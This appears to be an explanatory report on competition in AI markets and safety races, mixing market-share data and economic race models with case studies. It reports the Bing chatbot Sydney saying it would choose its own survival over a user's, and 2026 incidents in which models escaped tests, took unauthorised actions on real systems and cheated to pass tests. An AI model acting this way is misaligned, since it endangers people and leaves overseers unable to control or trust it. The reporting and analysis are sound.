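*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a "data flywheel" in which customers learn from using a model, whereas Google improves its search engine with data from its users. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has to work out how to instruct it, test it and connect it to other software. It gets better at this with experience, and some of what it learns is useful only for that family of models.

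Suppose that adapting an unfamiliar model costs a company $100,000. Its experience with model A saves $40,000 when the next version of A comes out, but only $10,000 if the company switches to model B. Staying with A then costs $60,000 and moving to B costs $90,000, so the company has reason to switch only if B is worth at least $30,000 more to it, through better results or lower fees. If all the experience carried over to B, adapting either model would cost the same.

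In the model by Xu and colleagues, a developer knows that a rival will arrive later. It chooses a fee and also how open to be, meaning how much it publishes to help customers adapt its model. Openness attracts use now, but customers can reuse some of the published material with the rival's model. The developer's best strategy depends on how much customers learn:

| How much experience helps | Fee | Openness | What the customer does later |
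|---|---|---|---|
| A little | High | Full | Leaves for the rival |
| More | High | Restricted | Stays |
| A lot | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

In the last row, a low fee encourages customers to gain experience that later makes them reluctant to leave, so a low price today does not always mean a market will stay competitive.

The model also gives a reason for caution about forcing developers to be fully open. A developer that would have charged a low fee to keep its customers may expect to lose them under such a rule, and so raise the fee while it still has them. Those customers may then invest less in using AI.

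This kind of lock-in probably isn't enough to let one company dominate the market. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the models fixed, whereas the best model on OpenRouter often changes within months. In the invented example, a customer who could earn far more with a better model would switch despite the $30,000. Experience also keeps some customers with small developers. Lock-in would matter more if one developer already had most of the customers when progress slowed down.

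### Has ChatGPT lost its majority?

The market research company Sensor Tower (2026) reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen below 50 percent in March, for the first time. Sensor Tower counted each assistant's users across its app and website, counting people who used both only once. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives the shares for the end of May, and Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives the time people spent using assistants.

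| Assistant | Share of users | Monthly users | Minutes per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | over 1.1 billion | about 215 |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 662 million | 100 |
| Claude | 10.3% | 245 million | 120 |

Sensor Tower seems to count a person who uses two assistants twice, because dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 67 percent even though nobody has stopped using it. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May, two months after its share fell below half.

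ChatGPT's lead is larger in time spent than in users. It has 55 percent of these three assistants' users, but multiplying users by minutes gives it 71 percent of the total time. Many people counted as Gemini users evidently open it only occasionally.

The worldwide figures also seem to leave out Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June by QuestMobile's count and would rank ahead of Claude. Adding Doubao's users would lower ChatGPT's share to about 40 percent. But most people in China can't choose ChatGPT and few people elsewhere use Doubao, so worldwide market share is a poor measure of the competition either company faces.

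Another research company, Apptopia, had already put ChatGPT's share at 45.3 percent in January 2026, down from 69.1 percent a year earlier. Apptopia looked only at mobile apps and gave xAI's Grok 15.2 percent, whereas Sensor Tower put Grok below 5 percent in May. Both companies found that ChatGPT's share had fallen, but they disagree on who has gained most.

Users can switch quickly when they have a reason. After OpenAI made a deal with the US defence department (worth $200 million, according to The American Bazaar), about three times as many Americans as usual deleted the ChatGPT app. Anthropic had turned down a partnership with the department, and many of them seem to have moved to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for the first five days of March, and its share of the American market rose from 4.4 percent to almost 14 percent in the year to May.

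Although ChatGPT soon led in downloads again, even a brief shift like this from Google to Bing is hard to imagine, given how few people chose Bing in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

### What could keep people with one assistant?

About one in five users of AI apps has more than one, according to Apptopia. Most assistants have a free version, so trying another usually costs nothing. Paying for two is less attractive, since a subscription costs the same however little someone uses it. Korinek and Vipra suggest that companies could offer several assistants for a single fee. Few users pay for even one assistant so far. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude has the highest share of paying users in the industry, at 13 percent.

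#### Memory and connected services

An assistant that remembers its user's job, family and earlier projects gives better answers than one without that information. This makes users less likely to switch, much as a seller's ratings make it harder to leave eBay. Switching is easier where people can take the information with them. A page of facts is easy to copy into another assistant, but years of conversations and documents are harder to move.

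Memory could also discourage multi-homing. Someone who discusses work with ChatGPT and health with Claude splits their history between two assistants, so neither can draw on all of it. As memory becomes more useful, this person has a stronger reason to use one assistant for everything.

Connections to other services could matter more, because they can create an indirect network effect. If people order food and book flights through an assistant, shops and airlines will first connect to the assistant with the most users, and users will prefer the one with the most connections. Game consoles compete in a similar way. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2023 by letting outsiders build customised versions of ChatGPT, and they soon built more than a hundred thousand. But an airline that has connected to one assistant may need little extra work to connect to a second, which would help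 smaller assistants keep up.

#### Phones and computers

Google can show Gemini to people who never looked for an assistant. Huang attributes part of Gemini's growth to its placement in Android and Google's other products. The research on search defaults suggests that this kind of placement is valuable.

Default placement isn't always enough, though. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant with Windows, but Copilot isn't among the three most popular assistants in Sensor Tower's figures. Doubao became popular in China even though phone makers there give their own AI apps the best positions. Over a billion people have chosen to use ChatGPT without it being preinstalled on their phones. Defaults probably matter most to people who haven't yet formed a habit of using one assistant, and their number is shrinking.

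Under Apple's arrangement with Google, one company supplies the model and the other runs the assistant. In January 2026 they announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini, including those behind its assistant, Siri. Google pays Apple to get its search users, whereas here Apple is the customer and iPhone users still talk to Siri. Google gains a very large buyer for its models, but Apple keeps its relationship with users and could later change suppliers without most of them noticing.

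### Chips, models and assistants compared

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and five equal companies score 2,000 (five times 20 squared). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Du calculated the index for AI models. The other figures are calculated from the market shares above and StatCounter's search market shares.

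| Market | Index | Number of equal companies with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors for data centres, early 2024 | about 9,600 | 1.0 |
| Web search, September 2026 | about 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI assistants, end of May 2026 | about 3,050 | 3.3 |
| AI models, at the start of Du's three-year comparison | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| AI models, three years later | 2,086 | 4.8 |

**Chips and cloud.** Nvidia has come closest to taking a whole market, though the chip figure is old and excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Amazon and Microsoft are also developing their own, so Nvidia's largest customers are its most likely challengers. If they succeed, a few very large companies will probably own both chips and data centres. Smaller companies can enter the business of running models, and the number of companies doing this on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in about a year. But most of the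 new ones run open-weight models, and they need chips from the same few suppliers.

Several model developers are likely to remain as long as followers can get within a few months of the leader at a much lower cost. They may all be current developers, with no new entrants. On OpenRouter, the number of developers of open-weight models kept rising through 2025, while the number that sold closed models stayed at ten from April to December. A monopoly would become much more likely if one developer's AI made its research several times faster than its rivals'. Public benchmarks might not show this at first, because the developer could use its best model internally before selling it.

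Assistants will probably stay more concentrated than models, because people form habits and most don't compare products the way software developers do. ChatGPT's large share of the time people spend using assistants is a better sign of its strength than its share of users. But no assistant seems likely to dominate as Google does in search while people can use a second one for free. Memory and connected services could change that, and so could Google and Apple, which together control the software on almost every phone outside China.

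## Why might a winner-takes-all prize lead firms to neglect safety?

Making an AI model safe takes time, because its developer has to test it, look for ways people could misuse it, fix the faults and sometimes postpone the release. If the first firm to finish will win almost the whole market, each month of this work raises the chance that a rival finishes first, so each firm has a reason to do a little less of it. But if every firm cuts back equally, their chances of winning stay the same and the winner's product is more dangerous. This is a safety race, a contest in which firms gain speed by spending less effort on safety.

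*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the neglect of safety under competition as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. A price war is also a collective action problem for the firms involved, but it benefits their customers, whereas a race that neglects safety can harm customers and people who never bought the product. Askell and her co-authors, all then affiliated with OpenAI, want firms to keep up an acceptable level of safety while they compete on everything else.

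### A race between two firms

An invented example shows how the winner's share of the prize affects the risk of disaster. Two firms each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, and a firm's speed is 1 − s. Its chance of winning is its speed divided by the two firms' combined speed. The winner's product causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, both firms get nothing. Otherwise the winner gets a share a of the prize and the loser gets the rest.

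Suppose the winner takes everything and both firms start with a speed of 0.1. Each wins half the time and avoids disaster 90 percent of the time, so each has a 45 percent chance of getting the prize. If firm A raises its speed to 0.23, its chance of getting the prize rises to 54 percent and firm B's falls to 27 percent. B's best reply is a speed of 0.30, A's best reply to that is about 0.33, and both firms settle near that speed. Each still wins half the time, but a third of races now end in disaster, so each has only a 33 percent chance of getting the prize.

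In general, a firm with speed x whose rival has speed y can expect to receive

[a·x(1 − x) + (1 − a)·y(1 − y)] / (x + y).

Neither firm wants to change its speed when the derivative with respect to x is zero. Setting x equal to y gives a speed of (2a − 1)/(4a − 1), which is also the risk of disaster.

| Winner's share of the prize | Risk of disaster | What each firm can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% of the prize |
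| 60% | 14% | 43% |
| 75% | 25% | 38% |
| 90% | 31% | 35% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% |

The zero in the top row is unrealistic, because real firms lose money while they wait and the two firms here don't. In the row where the winner gets 75 percent of the prize, the risk is already three quarters of its winner-takes-all level, so a market can produce a race in which firms neglect safety even when it is far from tipping completely.

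If the winner takes everything, the risk rises from 40 percent with three firms toward 50 percent as more join.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later theory refers back to. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

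A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For firms, 1 − e is much like the loser's share of the prize.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half.

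The table gives the risk of disaster in percent, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ at 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Only their own | 33 | 67 | 19 | 44 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 | 23 | 45 |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. The exception is that extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With the importance of capability (μ) at 10 and enmity (e) at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

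Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because no team can tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to limit its safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If its lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the runner-up could draw level only by abandoning safety entirely. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

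### Large leads and what rivals know

The size of the lead matters in practice because firms can see roughly how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* so that the better competitor usually wins but can lose by chance. They wrote about two states, but the mathematics would be the same for two firms. In their model, rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which any lead, however small, decides the race.

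A lead also makes the firm ahead more careful and the firm behind more reckless. Suppose that in the two-firm example, where the winner takes everything, the leader's speed counts ten times as much as its rival's. The leader then chooses a speed of 0.17 and the rival 0.44. The risk of disaster falls from 33 to 23 percent because the more careful firm usually wins.

People behave similarly in experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose in each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Unsafe steps raise the chance that a player loses everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. These results are decent evidence about how people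 react to losing a race, but weaker evidence about companies, which have customers, lawyers and regulators to consider.

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real firms can watch each other and adjust, which might allow them to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits.

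If the danger is low, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead may pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So greater danger can make selfish firms more careful, as long as they recognise it.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about what firms have developed internally, whereas the 2013 model suggests that it is safer if firms don't know each other's progress. I think timing explains the disagreement.

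Knowing a rival's position is dangerous if a firm chooses its level of safety only once, because the firm can then work out exactly how much safety to give up. If firms keep choosing, the same knowledge also lets each one check that the other is still holding back from cutting safety.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds a hazard and can announce it. A competitor that hears the announcement learns that rushing is dangerous, but it may also infer that the laboratory has made a lot of progress, which gives the competitor a commercial reason to hurry.

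### When safety pays

In the two-firm example so far, safety only slows firms down, but it can also raise sales. If customers paid in proportion to safety, so that a winner with safety s earned only s times the full prize, the risk of disaster would fall from 33 to 20 percent.

Competition can increase safety when safer firms win customers from their rivals. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers companies such as travel agencies that use the same AI model in their chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking costs its agency money, and an agency with fewer accidents can take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Tsoy considers everyday errors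 of this kind and leaves out catastrophes.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. An AI model is an experience good, and people may learn that it is unsafe only after an accident. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which firms that ignore safety risk being found out and losing their sales. Suppose an unsafe firm works twice as fast as a safe rival and so takes two thirds of current sales, instead of the half it would get at equal speed. Leaving aside any final prize, the firm can expect to sell more by ignoring safety unless its chance of being found out is above 25 percent.

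Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, where the victims suffer harms that the developer doesn't.

Liability can make a developer pay for the harm it causes. If the firm that caused a disaster in the two-firm example also had to pay a penalty as large as the prize, the risk would fall from 33 to 17 percent. Askell and colleagues think liability, regulation and market pressure are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also cites research on other products in which greater liability sometimes had little or no effect on safety.

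In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out how much liability a single firm should bear. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of any harm. It would then release its product when society would want it to.

With two firms, even the right level of liability may not be enough to prevent them from neglecting safety. In the model, each firm either launches now or spends a period testing. Each product has an independent 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal any fault. A firm that launches an unsafe product alone loses 4.5 times what the whole market earns in a period. If both launch, they split the market and each bears half that loss. A firm that launches a safe product first keeps 75 percent of the market when its rival joins. The table shows a firm's expected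 profit over two periods, with 1 equal to the whole market's earnings in one period.

| | Rival launches now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches now | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Firm tests first | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Each firm earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn 0.43, even though each would earn 0.48 if both tested first. If the first firm to launch kept only 60 percent of the market, each would want to do whatever the other did. They might then both test, or both launch because each feared the other would.

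Choi and colleagues also find that firms can be too cautious about launching. When testing is unreliable and the two products are very similar, each firm may delay its launch to learn from the other's mistakes. Both can then hold back even though they would earn more in total by launching.

### How much could the race add to the risk?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on a race between three AI developers. A delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard. In the model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

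Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value. The first term contains N because each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard it creates. The second is the value of taking the prize from the others.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half. Three competing developers then require a reduction of about 8.3 percent a month, while a common rule that maximised their joint profit would require only 0.25 percent. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, while the same progress under the common rule takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk. As in the two-firm example, a smaller prize makes the race safer. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half,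 the risk in the race would be 49 percent.

These figures aren't forecasts, because the 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the levels. If each developer raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the developers would also race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If just one developer slowed to the common rule's pace, the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

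*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that one firm's believable promise to slow down can lead its rivals to slow down too. This is somewhat more hopeful than Gan's model, in which rivals may respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects the technology to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, and it would have no chance of winning the prize. Firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This could explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely call for regulation while building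 the technology as fast as possible.

### What if firms are wrong about the prize?

Firms act on the prize they expect, which may be larger than the real one. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some economists think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Google, for instance, was a late entrant. AI development may also have no end point, so a firm that loses its lead one year could regain it the next. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one way to help firms cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

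In the two-firm example, suppose the firms would share the prize equally but both believe the winner takes everything. Both choose a speed of one third, and they run a 33 percent risk of disaster for a prize that doesn't depend on winning.

Correcting only one firm's mistake still leaves a 19 percent risk of disaster. The mistaken firm chooses a speed of 0.23, and the better-informed firm chooses 0.09 instead of zero. The better-informed firm gains nothing from winning as such, but it hurries a little to keep the more reckless firm's product from winning.

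## What has competition done to AI safety in practice?

In February 2023 Microsoft and Google announced chatbots within a day of each other, and critics soon accused both of moving too fast. The race models predict such haste, since each company could gain by giving up a little safety. But a company can also release a bad product because nobody understands the technology yet or somebody made a mistake. One way to separate these causes is to ask what the company would probably have done without rivals.

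### Sydney

Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot in the new Bing was Sydney. Its replies to early testers could be hostile or very strange. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy.

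Most of the trouble came in long conversations, so on February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It began to relax the limits within a week.

Microsoft had received some warning. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called "Sidney". The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go more slowly. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times that a small test in India had used an early version of GPT-4 before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test.

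Competition very probably set the launch date, because the purpose of the new Bing was to take users from Google. It explains less well why Microsoft's testing didn't prevent the problem, because Microsoft had made a similar mistake in 2016, when there was no race to release chatbots. That year it put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

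More time before release would probably have made Bing's chatbot less likely to threaten people. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in ChatGPT five weeks later, after what it described as six months of safety work, and that version never became notorious for threats. But Microsoft and OpenAI also tuned and instructed the model differently, so the extra weeks may not fully explain the difference.

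### Bard

Google is a better test of competition's effects because it kept its working chatbots from the public until ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google had created a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and that it planned to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept.

Bloomberg described the results that April, drawing on internal documents and interviews with employees. Staff who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar", and one wrote that its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. Another asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. Members of Google's review team concluded that Bard wasn't ready, and according to Bloomberg their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. She replied that she had added to the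 reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch.

Without ChatGPT, Google would almost certainly have waited longer to release a chatbot. But its earlier caution was only partly about safety. AI answers threatened its advertising, and its managers had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. A monopolist that withholds a product to protect its profits also deprives people of something useful.

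Nick Fox, Google's head of search, defended the company's slow start by telling Smith that people don't want incorrect information and that a "bedrock of trust and accuracy has served us well". Smith takes this to mean that Google, because of its brand, needed a competitor to go first and get people used to less reliable answers. That strategy makes commercial sense, but it's hard to reconcile with Google's rush to release Bard once the competitor had gone first. Fox was also speaking in 2026, after Google had recovered, which made its patience easier to defend.

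Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that his company, too, had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Claude and Bard both reached the public in March 2023. By then ChatGPT had shown that people wanted chatbots, and one company could no longer keep them off the market by holding back its own.

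### Has testing become shorter?

Press reports suggest that competition has shortened safety testing, at least at OpenAI. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week in May 2024. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

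These figures aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 included making the model safer as well as testing it. OpenAI also writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, and one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

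Spending on safety is even harder to measure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team doing this research never got close to that much. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

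A proper study of competition's effect on safety would compare how similar models are tested under strong and weak competition. Nobody seems to have done one, and companies don't routinely publish how much time or money they spend on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, none of the main developers got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. But all of those developers have rivals, so the grades can't show what a company without rivals would do.

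Better evidence comes from another industry, vehicle emissions testing. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that private garages in New York State passed a larger share of cars when they had more local competitors. Drivers wanted to pass, and the pollution mostly harmed other people. The parallel with AI is closest where customers want fewer restrictions and other people suffer the harm.

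### What the companies' policies say about rivals

Each of the three leading American developers has a written policy on catastrophic risks, and all three policies take account of what competitors do.

OpenAI's clause on competitors is the most direct. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Fortune (2025) reports that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute,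 objected to the clause when it appeared.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such adjustment, so it has probably never used the clause. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still applying the existing one on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it then rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level.

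Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, the framework says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Because this is one factor in a routine decision, outsiders may never know whether it has changed the outcome. But Google has dropped an earlier statement that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

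The reasoning is correct for only some dangers. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and each company's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon. If the safeguards fail independently, someone who tries each model once has about a 27 percent chance of getting help. If one company has no safeguards, that person always gets help, however good the other two companies' safeguards are.

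Now suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and that the chance of this is 5 percent for a careful developer and 20 percent for a careless one. The chance that at least one model escapes is 14 percent if all three developers are careful, 28 percent if one is careless and 39 percent if two are. A company's own care therefore still matters a lot when a rival is careless. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It mentions rivals' weak safeguards when discussing the release of models that people could misuse, but not the release of models that might themselves act dangerously. For protection against model theft, it allows comparison with other companies in both cases.

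#### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

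Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 8, blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

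| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

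The first two commitments apply only to AI models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Neither covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the most dangerous situation in models of AI races. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the company would make that decision.

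This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason. According to its policy, the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do.

A company without rivals might still have wanted to change the old rule, because the rule depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling this out for one threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult", and a monopolist would have had the same trouble with its tests. But it could have paused earlier, to be safe, without worrying about being overtaken.

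### Lawsuits and customers

Some commercial pressures, such as the threat of lawsuits, favour safety. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

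No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true, but lawsuits already seem to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls. It may already have been working on them, but the timing suggests that the suit at least sped them up.

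The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI rushed the testing and release of GPT-4o to beat Google. If so, competition contributed to the harm, and OpenAI is now paying for it through liability. Liability would also work on a monopolist, which can be sued just as easily.

Business customers have their own reasons to want reliable models. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about a refund. In a survey that year by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 46 percent of companies that had changed AI models gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than cited price or performance. But a bank that cites security may mainly mean keeping its customers' records from leaking, and it has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

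Customers' interests and public safety sometimes coincide. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an outside review of OpenAI's models attributed their behaviour to the pursuit of high scores. A customer who asks a model to repair a program doesn't want it to cheat to pass the tests, so a developer that corrects this behaviour makes its model both safer and more useful to customers.

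Competition for staff may also help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account, but the spread of safety policies is consistent with it. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, which probably helped too. A monopolist would face less pressure from its researchers, since they would have no competitor to join.

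### The pauses of 2026

Incidents over the summer led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for about two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

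The Hugging Face breach looks more like an error than a result of rivalry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A monopolist could have made the same mistake. But monitoring takes a lot of computing, which gives a company in a race a reason to believe it's unnecessary. OpenAI's new monitoring system, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, adds about 20 percent to the computing they need, so a 100-day run takes about 120 days on the same chips.

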